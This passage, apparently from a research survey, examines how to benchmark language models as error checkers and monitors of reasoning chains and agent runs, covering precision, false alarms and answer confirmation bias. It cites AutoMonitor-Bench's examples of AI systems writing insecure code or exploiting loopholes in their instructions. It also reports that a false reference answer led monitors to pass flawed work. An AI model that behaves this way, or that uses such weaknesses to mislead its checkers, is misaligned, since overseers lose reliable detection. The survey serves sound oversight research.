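The assumption of equal spread is doubtful, because one group of scores was more spread out than the other in all 42 conditions that Cacioli tested. But unequal spread makes little difference at the midpoint threshold. If one group's scores are 1.6 times as spread out as the other's, and the four-option score and the false-alarm rate stay the same, precision is between 35% and 37%, whichever group is wider. Unequal spread matters more at the strictest threshold in the earlier table, where precision could be anywhere from 61% to 74%.

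The assumption that the model separates statements equally well in both formats is stronger. A forced choice lets the model compare the options, which may help. For the weakest of Cacioli's models, the separation was 1.91 in forced choice but about 1.45 when he calculated it from the probability the model assigned to its own written answers. In the 191-statement run, that difference would lower the precision from 34% to about 26%. The other two models showed larger gaps. However, the two measurements involved different tasks, and the better models were close to perfect in forced choice, where small changes in accuracy produce large changes in the estimated separation.

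The statements in a real run also depend on one another. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool that checks every statement in a reasoning chain and marks later statements that depend on a flagged one. In two of its samples, the tool found every error, but its precision was below 10%. In one of them, it wrongly flagged an early statement about sums of consecutive integers because it had looked up a similar but different claim, which led it to flag 18 steps in a row. Overall, 44% of its false alarms came from an earlier flag in this way. A person can dismiss such a group of flags by checking the first one, so clustered false alarms may take less time to review than the same number of separate ones.

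### Asking whether there is an error at all

The calculation predicts that models will do worse when they have to decide for themselves whether something is wrong. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *MMErroR* on 1,997 reasoning chains about images. GPT-5 had inserted one error into each chain, and 20 experts helped check the results. The tested model had to say whether the error was misreading the image, misunderstanding the question, applying the wrong knowledge, or reasoning badly. Naming the type of error is a different task from locating it, but comparing the two versions of the question is still useful.

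In one version, the model was told that the chain contained an error and chose among the four types. In the other, it could also answer "no error". All 12 models scored lower in the second version.

| Model | Knows there is an error | Has to decide | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.7% | 61.4% | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.3% | 58.5% | 5.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.2% | 51.6% | 8.6 |
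| Grok 4 | 60.2% | 47.6% | 12.6 |
| GLM-4.6V | 50.2% | 28.7% | 21.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 18.1% | 21.3 |

Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 tied when they were told there was an error, but were 4 points apart when they had to decide whether there was one. The order of the models stayed broadly the same, which supports using forced choice to compare them. Forced-choice scores predict scores on the other test less reliably, since the drop ranged from 5 to 21 points.

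A small loss doesn't necessarily show good judgment. Every chain in MMErroR is faulty, so a model that never answered "no error" would lose nothing. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, their benchmark can't measure false alarms.

The correction for guessing is reliable only if each answer is right equally often, which is not the case in this benchmark. With four options, the correction lowers Gemini's score from 66.7% to 56%. But "wrong knowledge" accounts for 44% of the errors, so a model that always chose that answer would score 44% without reading anything. Three of the 12 models scored less than that.

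### Finding the right sentence without judging it

*Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (Zhang and Beheshti, 2026) measured the false alarms that MMErroR leaves out. It used pairs of clinical notes that differ in one sentence, which is wrong in one note and right in the other. The 15 models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, saw one note at a time and had to say whether it contained an error. A model got a pair right only if it flagged the faulty note and cleared the correct one. Flipping a coin for each note would get a pair right 25% of the time.

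Thirteen of the 15 models did worse than that. Most of their mistakes came from giving both notes the same answer. This problem was hard to see in the usual F1 score, because a model that flags every note in a balanced set gets a respectable-looking 2/3 without getting any pairs right.

Zhang and Beheshti also found that when a model flagged both the faulty note and its corrected version, it had usually cited the erroneous sentence as evidence in the faulty one. If asked to pick the one wrong sentence in that note, the model might well have chosen correctly, even though it failed to recognize that the corrected note was fine. One possible explanation is that the altered sentence often contains the diagnosis or the name of the infection, which a model might cite in any note because it is the most important part. Tests built from agent runs could have the same problem if their makers tend to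 alter the most important statement.

### Recall without precision

Tests on scientific papers show that models have quickly become better at finding errors without a list of options, but it is hard to say how reliable their flags are. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) introduces CRED, a benchmark that tests how well models check economics papers on the effects of government policies. Its main measure is *recall*, the share of errors a model finds. On papers with a single planted error, the best recall rose from about 30% to 99% in eighteen months. The best models still missed one error in six in February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% in July.

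Recall fell when a paper contained more than one error. This matters because error-spotting items always contain exactly one error, while the average coding run had about 18. The models' stated confidence was also too unreliable to show which papers a person could safely leave unchecked.

A model could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so the 99% recall should be read alongside the model's precision. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision by having an expert judge the findings, but they used an earlier model, Codex 5.5 high, which had the best recall when they chose it. One model's precision can't be combined with another's recall, because a newer model may find more errors partly by flagging more readily.

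The gap makes the results of real audits hard to interpret. Cowen (2026), in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, quotes a report in The Economist that Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott ran an AI verifier on 1,000 papers written by AI. The verifier reported errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. If its precision is high, most of these papers are seriously flawed, but if it is low, many of the severe errors may be false alarms. A verifier that flags every paper also doesn't help readers decide which ones to read.

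SPOT, an older benchmark of 91 real errors in published papers, did report both measures for the same model. According to *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, the best model on it in 2025, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, meaning that only about one in 16 of its flags matched a known error. The true precision was probably somewhat higher, because SPOT counts a real error as a false alarm if nobody had reported it before. Models have improved a great deal since then.

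More recent reports from individual fields are mixed. In November 2026, an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 reported 872 major errors after checking 659 astrophysics papers in detail. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of these were the AI's own mistakes. In one case, the audit flagged a paper's claim that its simulations matched observations, which an astrophysicist thought was generous but supported by the evidence. He looked at only a few of the 872, so the share that are real errors is unknown.

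*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a mathematician's better experience. AI checked a few dozen papers and flagged mistakes in five, all of them real. With so few flags, even a checker with a precision of only 55% would get all five right about once in 20 tries. But the AI also raised far fewer flags per paper than the astrophysics audit did, as one would expect from a higher threshold for flagging. Neither account shows how many errors the AI missed.

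### Reporting misses and false alarms together

*AutoMonitor-Bench* gives both rates for every model. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, collected 1,505 cases in which an AI system misbehaved, for instance by writing insecure code or exploiting a loophole in its instructions, and paired each with a harmless response to the same kind of request. The 22 tested models had to say whether each of the 3,010 responses showed misbehavior. This is not quite the same as spotting a false statement, but the scoring would transfer directly:

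miss rate = misbehavior that the model did not flag / all misbehavior

false-alarm rate = harmless responses that the model flagged / all harmless responses

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Models with lower miss rates tended to have higher false-alarm rates (correlation −0.54). GPT-5-Mini, for example, missed little but raised more false alarms, whereas gpt-oss-120b rarely flagged anything harmless. If the models had differed only in their thresholds for flagging a statement, the correlation would have been much closer to −1. Some models were worse than others on both rates, so the models also differed in how well they told faulty statements from harmless ones.

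Yang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of answers that a misleading hint had swayed. Afterward it missed very little misbehavior of almost any kind, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the harmless responses, depending on the category. A test without harmless cases would not have revealed these false alarms. Training on insecure code worked better for detecting insecure code. The miss rate in that category fell from 59% to zero, with false alarms at only 3%, but the model missed 86% of the cases in which code exploited a loophole.

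Even a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about five false alarms in a run as long as the earlier example, which had 173 correct statements. Precision would also be much higher on AutoMonitor-Bench than in ordinary use, because half the benchmark's cases are misbehavior. The two rates are more useful than precision here because anyone can combine them with the share of errors they expect in their own runs.

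### Ways to make the test more like real checking

A test maker can add a **"none is wrong" option** and include some items in which every statement is correct. An item is then no longer certain to contain an error, and a script can still grade the answers. But the test score now depends on the threshold. The next table again uses the model with a separation of 2, on the assumption that it picks the most suspicious of four statements if that statement's suspicion score is above the threshold and otherwise answers "none".

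| Threshold | Right on items with an error | Right on items without one |
|---|---|---|
| None (forced choice) | 82% | – |
| 1.0 | 77% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 66% | 76% |
| 2.0 | 49% | 91% |

If half the items have no error, the overall score is 63% at the lowest threshold and about 70% at the other two, although the model's ability is the same at all three. Test makers should therefore report the two columns separately. They also need to make items without errors a substantial part of the test. If these items made up only 5%, a model could ignore the new option and still score almost as well.

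A test can instead ask the model to mark every statement it thinks is wrong, with the number of wrong statements varying from item to item. This format is closest to checking a real run, and CRED's results suggest that it would reveal a weakness that items with a single error don't show. It also takes the most work to build, because somebody has to recheck every statement after each change. The test maker must also decide how to give partial credit. If an answer counts only when every mark is right, a model that finds two of three errors scores zero, the same as a model that finds none.

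A simpler version asks for a stated number of wrong statements, such as two out of six. Random guessing would then be right once in 15 tries on average. The model needs no threshold for calling a statement wrong, but the question again reveals that errors exist and how many there are.

**Error-free controls.** Test makers have the original of every statement they alter, so they can have the model judge each version separately. Zhang and Beheshti scored their clinical notes this way. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark on grammar and translation, similarly advises contributors to correct the error in a sentence and test it again, to see whether the model was flagging something else. If the model still reports an error, the contributor can submit the corrected sentence as an error-free item.

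Controls roughly double the cost of running the test. They must also be free of errors, or a model that finds a real mistake will be scored as raising a false alarm. This may have happened to some of the judges that flagged successful runs in the restart experiments. Still, controls are probably the most worthwhile of these remedies, since they measure false alarms directly and require little new writing.

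The model can rate how likely each statement is to be wrong, from 0 to 100. A researcher can then try every threshold instead of relying on the model's own. A common summary is the *area under the curve*, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty statement gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen correct one. This probability is about 0.92 for a separation of 2.

The ratings have to be fine-grained enough to rank the statements, and they aren't always. On SPOT, the models' confidence was consistently low. But the ratings don't have to be accurate as probabilities. If a model rates faulty statements at 30 and correct ones at 10, the ratings are wrong as probabilities but still rank every faulty statement above every correct one. With enough labeled examples, a researcher could set the threshold at 20. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) developed a more rigorous method for agents'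 trajectories, E-valuator, which turns a checker's scores into a decision rule with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failures the rule catches, which depends on how well the scores separate good runs from bad ones.

A ranked list is a simpler alternative. Xi and colleagues used one in FLAWS so that human reviewers could concentrate on the most suspicious passages. If the model in the main example listed the ten most suspicious of the 191 statements, seven or eight of them would be faulty on average. That would help a reviewer with limited time, but it would leave more than half of the run's errors unfound.

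### The case for forced choice

These remedies lose some of the practical advantages of forced choice. A script can grade forced-choice answers, whereas a model that grades free critiques makes mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of incorrect ones. If the tested model is right half the time, the judge will accept 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, the judge will accept 84%. A real difference of 40 points therefore shrinks to 24. A researcher can correct for this, but only by measuring the judge's error rates on answers that people have labeled.

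The main scientific argument for forced choice is that its score doesn't depend on a threshold, which can easily shift. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, in safety tests, the general instructions given to a model changed how readily it responded in a certain way more consistently than they changed how well it told cases apart. Two teams could therefore have the same model judge the same statements with slightly different prompts and report quite different error-detection rates.

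*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) shows how misleading such a rate can be on its own. A model had to detect reasoning chains from which the researchers had removed a step. With one prompt it caught 79% of them and raised false alarms on 20% of the intact chains. A prompt that specifically mentioned omissions raised the detection rate to 90%, but false alarms went up to 50%. Under the equal-variance assumption, the separation is the difference between the two rates after converting each to a position on the normal curve:

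*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

This gives 1.65 for the first prompt and 1.28 for the second. With the second prompt, the model caught more errors but was worse at telling flawed chains from intact ones.

Prompts can also change the separation, so wording still matters in a forced-choice test. A generic prompt in the same study caught only 31% of the omissions at the same 20% false-alarm rate, a separation of 0.35. In Cacioli's experiments, telling models to be cautious moved their thresholds only slightly, reduced the separation, and made them refuse some questions.

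No single threshold for flagging a statement as wrong is also right for every user. Someone whose agent is about to delete files may accept 20 false alarms to prevent one mistake, while someone sorting through thousands of finished runs may not. A forced-choice test lets users choose their own threshold. It measures how well a model can tell wrong statements from right ones, which limits how well any threshold can work. A model that does badly when told that exactly one of four statements is wrong is unlikely to do well without that information.

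The inference is weaker for a good score, and weakest near the top of the scale. Cacioli recommends distractors hard enough to keep models' scores between 70% and 85%, where estimates of the separation are most precise. Current models may already score above that range on easy items, so a test maker would need closer distractors or subtler errors. A few hundred error-free controls would then give the false-alarm rate, which the forced-choice items can't measure.

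## Spotting the error versus solving the task again

A model can pick out the faulty statement without following the agent's reasoning. It might solve the task itself and compare the results, remember a published solution, or already know that the statement is false. These abilities are all useful, but they fail in different situations, so a score that mixes them is a poor guide to how well a model would check unfamiliar work.

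### Four ways to get the hotel item right

In the hotel item, the traveler has $700 for a two-night trip, the search result gives a price of $140 per night, and the false statement is "The $140 covers both nights". A model could choose that statement in any of these ways:

| What the model does | How it finds the false statement | When this stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the reasoning | It compares each statement with the search result | The context leaves out the search result |
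| Solves the task again | It works out that lodging costs $280 and $420 remains, and picks the statement that doesn't fit | The task is too hard for it, or the faulty reasoning gives the right figures |
| Recalls a solution | It has seen this trip in a public set of planning problems | The trip is new, or the test maker has changed the price |
| Knows an isolated fact | Hotels usually quote prices per night | This hotel quotes a price for the whole stay |

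A model could choose the right option by spotting the error, by solving the task again, or by using a surface cue if the options contain one. Its answer would be the same in each case, so the item can't show which method it used. To tell them apart, researchers need items on which the methods lead to different answers.

Most of this research is designed to separate checking the reasoning from solving the task again, usually by pairing faulty reasoning with a correct final answer. A model that only solves the task and compares final answers will miss the fault because the answers match.

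### Faulty reasoning with a correct answer

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a set of 1,001 such solutions, called VAIR (for "valid answer, invalid reasoning"). They started with correct solutions to school and competition mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws. They removed from the problem a fact the solution needed, deleted an essential step, shuffled the steps, or had a language model write a circular argument that asserted the answer. They then checked every item by hand.

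Nine models graded each solution from 0 to 3, using six worked examples as a guide. A grade of 3 meant no flaws, so any lower grade for a VAIR solution counted as correct. The models also solved the original problems and graded two control sets, one of sound solutions and one of flawed solutions with wrong answers. For comparison, 195 people in the United States did the same four tasks on a smaller set of grade-school problems.

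| Task | Nine models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the problem | 94.7% or more | 80.8% |
| Grade a sound solution | 90.5% or more | 83.1% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a wrong answer | 97.4% or more | 80.3% |
| Grade a flawed solution with a correct answer | 25.2% to 83.4% | 74.5% |

The models were nearly perfect at solving the problems and at rejecting wrong answers, but most did much worse at grading flawed solutions with the right answer (VAIR solutions). OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, at 25.2%, and GPT-5 scored 51.6%. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at about 79%. People were only 6.3 percentage points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems. They also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more when grading VAIR solutions.

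The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because the models' scores also cover harder competition problems, which they graded less accurately. People also did little better than chance when a step was missing, the flaw the models had the most trouble with.

Sun and colleagues attribute much of the gap to an *answer confirmation bias*. Models often solved the problem first, got a matching answer, and then overlooked the flaw or explained it away. In one problem, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stops after 20 miles, and stops again 15 miles before the end. The altered solution gives 40 miles remaining after the first stop and then 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step that subtracts 15. DeepSeek R1 identified the missing step but attributed it to the student doing the subtraction "internally".

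To test this explanation, the researchers took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted and added 1 to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of them. Replacing only the models' internal activations for the answer with those for the wrong answer had a similar effect. This is good evidence that the answer influences the verdict, but it doesn't show that the models would otherwise have noticed the original flaw, because a solution with a wrong answer should be rejected anyway.

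The researchers suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards models for correct final answers, but they did not test this. Training a model to judge individual steps doesn't seem to be enough to prevent the problem. Three process reward models, which are trained this way, caught between 41.6% and 67.8% of the VAIR flaws. Developers often label the training data for such models by checking how often a language model reaches the right answer from each step. A strong model can repair a missing or misplaced step, so the faulty step may get a good label.

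These results apply only partly to multiple-choice items. Solutions with shuffled or missing steps may contain no false statement to use as the correct answer. Some of the models' "failures" may also be reasonable disagreements about grading. GPT-5.4 flagged the order of one scrambled solution as "not ideal" but still gave it full marks. This was an error under the test's instructions, which said such a solution should lose marks, but it differs from accepting a false claim.

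### When the checker has the answer

A test maker can also give the model the correct answer and see whether this helps it check the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues did this with their 237 solutions to 79 physics questions. Eight models acted as monitors, deciding whether each solution contained an error and where it first occurred. They judged the solutions without the answer, and then with an answer labelled in the prompt as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

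With the answer, the monitors' balanced accuracy rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would score 50%. But they caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where the share they flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 flawed solutions with correct answers, that share fell by 8.3 points (95% confidence interval for the change −19.6 to +3.0). The answer may have made the monitors miss more of these errors or made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped.

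A program that flagged every solution whose conclusion differed from the given answer, without reading any of the reasoning, would have a balanced accuracy of 88.8%, higher than the monitors' average. But it would miss all 24 flawed solutions that reached the correct answer. Giving the monitors the answer also hid large differences between them. Qwen3-32B did little better than guessing without the answer, but with it caught 96.2% of the solutions with wrong conclusions, almost as many as Claude Fable 5 (98.8%).

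The researchers then gave seven of the monitors a false answer by presenting each flawed solution's wrong conclusion as correct. The share of flawed solutions the monitors flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 38.9 points lower than with no answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact faulty step without help, but it passed the solution in 98 of them (55.4%) when given the false answer. Strong monitors were also affected. Claude Fable 5's flag rate fell from 83.3% with no answer to 19.2% with the false one.

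False answers also led monitors to report errors that weren't there. When the researchers paired 50 sound solutions with wrong answers, the share that monitors flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a sound step in the middle of the reasoning rather than the conclusion.

This could easily happen by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and judged the official answers to 16 of them incorrect or physically defective. Makers of error-spotting tests should leave reference solutions out of the context, along with any indication of whether the agent's run succeeded.

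The result for correct answers is less certain than the others because it comes from only 24 solutions, and just two of their errors undermined the argument for the answer. The experiment with false answers is stronger evidence because it used the same solutions throughout and changed only the answer.

### The same problem in students' work

Models have similar trouble with human reasoning. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) studied 20,964 responses from a mathematics platform for schools. In 343 of them, the student had the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, a student might work out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign because "there are negatives". This gives −3, which is correct, but the same rule would give −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3.

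T5, a small model that the researchers trained on these data, caught 98.1% of misconceptions when the student's answer was wrong but only 57% when it was right. Gemini 3 Flash, without special training, caught 90.6% when the answer was wrong and 83.6% when it was right. Gemini's gap is fairly small, and the result for correct answers comes from only 61 cases. But flawed reasoning behind a correct answer was so rare that even Gemini would raise about four false alarms for every case it caught.

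Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the cases. In both, a common mistake happened to give the right answer for the numbers in the question. A teacher would want to change those numbers, but someone testing a checker could choose numbers like these on purpose.

Imran and Bulathwela also tested Gemini on solutions from PRM800K, a collection of model-written mathematics with human labels. It caught 93.5% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83% of those with correct answers. This 10.5-point drop is much smaller than most gaps on VAIR. The models differ, but the kind of flaw probably matters too, since PRM800K contains mistakes that a model made naturally, whereas about half of the VAIR solutions have missing or shuffled steps.

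### Solving without noticing the mistake

In *Exposing the Achilles' Heel*, Singh, Nambi and Vineet (2025) measured solving and checking in the same task. Their dataset, MWP-MISTAKE, has 4,961 solutions to mathematics problems from five sources. Some are correct, some have steps that a program altered, and some contain mistakes made by three small models. The model under test had to say whether the reasoning was correct, repair it if necessary, and give the final answer.

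Some models gave the right answer while noticing hardly any of the mistakes. On altered solutions to grade-school math problems, Llama-2-7b-chat had an F1 score of only 0.07 for judging the reasoning but gave the right final answer 72% of the time. It may have solved the problems itself, remembered the answers, or copied them from altered solutions that still included the right answer.

Models that were better at solving problems also weren't always better at checking reasoning. On JEEBench, a set of difficult entrance-exam problems, OpenAI's o1 gave the right final answer in 86% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%, but their F1 scores for judging the reasoning were 0.80 and 0.79. On three other sets, o1 judged the reasoning less accurately than GPT-4o. On ProcessBench, however, the related model o1-mini was far better than GPT-4o at finding the first error. MWP-MISTAKE includes solutions with deleted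 or reordered steps, which Singh and colleagues acknowledge are not explicit errors, and this may partly explain why the results differ. All of these models are now long out of date.

GPT-4o recognized the small models' faulty solutions more reliably than the altered ones, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.80. Singh and colleagues suggest that the small models' mistakes were easier to see because they ran through several steps. But these solutions also all had wrong final answers, so solving the problems again would have revealed the errors. A model that labeled every solution wrong would also have scored perfectly, because none of the small models' solutions was correct.

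The researchers also looked for signs that models had memorized the problems. They gave a model part of a problem and asked it to write the rest, with and without naming the dataset. If naming the dataset brings the completion closer to the original text, the model has probably seen that dataset in training. GPT-4o showed the largest effect, and small models such as Llama and Phi showed none. This suggests that GPT-4o had seen some of the problems, but not that it used its memory of them when checking solutions.

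Memorization could be a bigger problem in tests built from agents' runs, because many of the tasks come from public benchmarks. If a software problem has a published fix, a model may recognize a false claim about the cause without reading the agent's evidence. Sun and colleagues found similar results on older mathematics problems and on solutions from the newer ProcessBench, so memorization is unlikely to explain much of their models' performance.

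### Right verdicts with wrong explanations

Asking a model to explain its answer can reveal whether it has found the actual error. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a collection of 900 responses from GPT-4 and Llama 2 in which experts had labeled the errors. Models of that time missed most of the errors in some tasks. On a task that involved checking claims against evidence, one version of GPT-4 caught only about 12% of the faulty responses written by an earlier version. The researchers also read a sample of the explanations and found that open-weight models often gave wrong reasons even when they had correctly decided whether a response contained an error. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave better explanations but still made mistakes.

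*FindTheFlaws* separately scores whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can identify the flaw. Experts described the errors in its five datasets, which cover medicine, mathematics, science, law, programming and the constructed language Lojban. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at deciding whether a solution was flawed, but much worse at identifying the flaw.

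Some of the hardest items were arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave faulty reasons. Models did badly on these, but a human expert's description of the flaw also matched the reference in only 26.4% of cases, compared with 59.6% for a broader set of arguments about programs. Low scores on such items may therefore partly reflect disagreement about which flaw to name, or mistakes by the language model that graded the explanations.

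### Designs that separate the abilities

A test maker can adapt these methods to multiple-choice items. In a **correct-answer chain**, the faulty statement gives the right result for a wrong reason. Suppose two people share the hotel room for two nights, and the price is still $140 per night for the room. The options could be:

- A. The trip lasts two nights.
- B. Lodging costs $280 because each of the two travelers pays $140.
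- C. After lodging, $420 of the budget remains.

A model that works out the budget again will get $280 and $420, which match B and C. To see that B is false, it has to check B's reason against the search result. B's figure is right despite the faulty reason because there happen to be as many travelers as nights.

Unfamiliar tasks make recall and general knowledge less useful. The test maker can invent a hotel, change the prices, or use a booking site with unusual rules. If an item depends on such rules, the context has to include them. Otherwise, a low score may only show that the model lacked that information. This could explain some of the Lojban results in *FindTheFlaws*, where every model did much worse than human experts. The questions depend on Lojban's grammar, and a model can't check an argument about grammar it hasn't learned.

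The test can also require an explanation or a repair. Grading would stay simple if the model had to quote the evidence that contradicts the statement it chose, or pick the correct version from a second list. A repair should require the model to correct the statement itself. Singh and colleagues counted a repair as successful if the model flagged the reasoning and then reached the right final answer, but a model could do that by ignoring the faulty solution and starting again.

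Asking a model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict may also change how well it checks work. *When Does Verification Pay Off* (2025), which examines language models as both solvers and checkers, uses this approach and cites earlier work that found it more stable than multiple-choice formats.

With **a separate solving test**, the test maker gives each model the original tasks in a new session and compares its error-spotting on tasks it can and can't solve. For example, suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 tasks and score 64% on the corresponding four-option items:

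| | Items from the 60 tasks it solved | Items from the 40 tasks it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 54 right (90%) | 10 right (25%) |
| Model 2 | 39 right (65%) | 25 right (62.5%) |

Model 1 does no better than guessing on tasks it can't solve, which suggests that it finds errors by solving the task again. Model 2 can find errors in work that it couldn't have done itself, which is what scalable oversight requires. Real results would be harder to interpret, because difficult tasks tend to be harder to check, and a model that fails a whole task may still be able to redo the one step that matters. For agents' tasks, testing whether each model can solve them can also take a lot of computation, since each model has to complete a full run.

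Telling a model not to re-solve the problem is easier but less reliable. *AgentV-RL* (2026) includes a prompt with instructions for a checker to inspect the existing steps and not write a new solution. But the prompt also instructs the checker to use the expected answer to find errors, which encourages the kind of comparison that Yeadon and colleagues warn about. Many models in the VAIR study solved the problem first despite instructions to grade step by step.

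*VeryTrace* (2026) limits what the checker has to decide. A program recalculates the arithmetic, and a language model judges only whether each deduced claim follows from its stated premises. A similar test could give the model one statement with the evidence for it and leave out the overall task, so that the model has little to solve again. However, an agent may not write down all of its reasoning, and any such test covers only what it wrote.

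### When re-solving is a good way to check

Solving a task again can be a reasonable way to find mistakes. An accountant who adds up a column again and gets a different total has found a real problem. Yeadon and colleagues accept that a monitor can reasonably use a reliable answer as evidence. In the VAIR study, models caught at least 97.4% of flawed solutions with wrong answers, so an organization that only wants to stop wrong answers to easy problems may not care how its checker finds them.

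But this works only if the checker is good at the task. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker flags every answer that differs from its own. Assume that their mistakes are independent and that two wrong answers never match. If the checker solves 95% of the tasks, about 83% of its flags will be real errors (0.20 / 0.24). If it solves only 60%, the share falls to about 38% (0.20 / 0.52), because most disagreements come from the checker's mistakes. Re-solving is therefore least useful on the tasks where people most need help with supervision.

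Solving the task again also fails if the checker makes the same mistake as the agent. If both read $140 as the price of the whole stay, their budgets will agree. Shared mistakes are more likely when the two models are closely related.

Many agent tasks have no single right answer. Two good plans for the same trip may use different hotels, flights and museums, so a difference between the checker's plan and the agent's isn't evidence of an error. A different answer also doesn't show where the agent went wrong. When Yeadon and colleagues gave monitors the correct answer, the monitors missed far fewer of the flawed solutions but still identified the exact faulty step in only 37.9% of them.

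Checking the existing reasoning is also sometimes less work than solving the task again. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) has a language model answer a question about a program, then translates its reasoning into a formal version that other software can verify. Using that software to answer the original question directly often requires elaborate preparation and produces overly cautious results. The language model is good at ignoring irrelevant parts of the program, so the software only has to check the stated steps.
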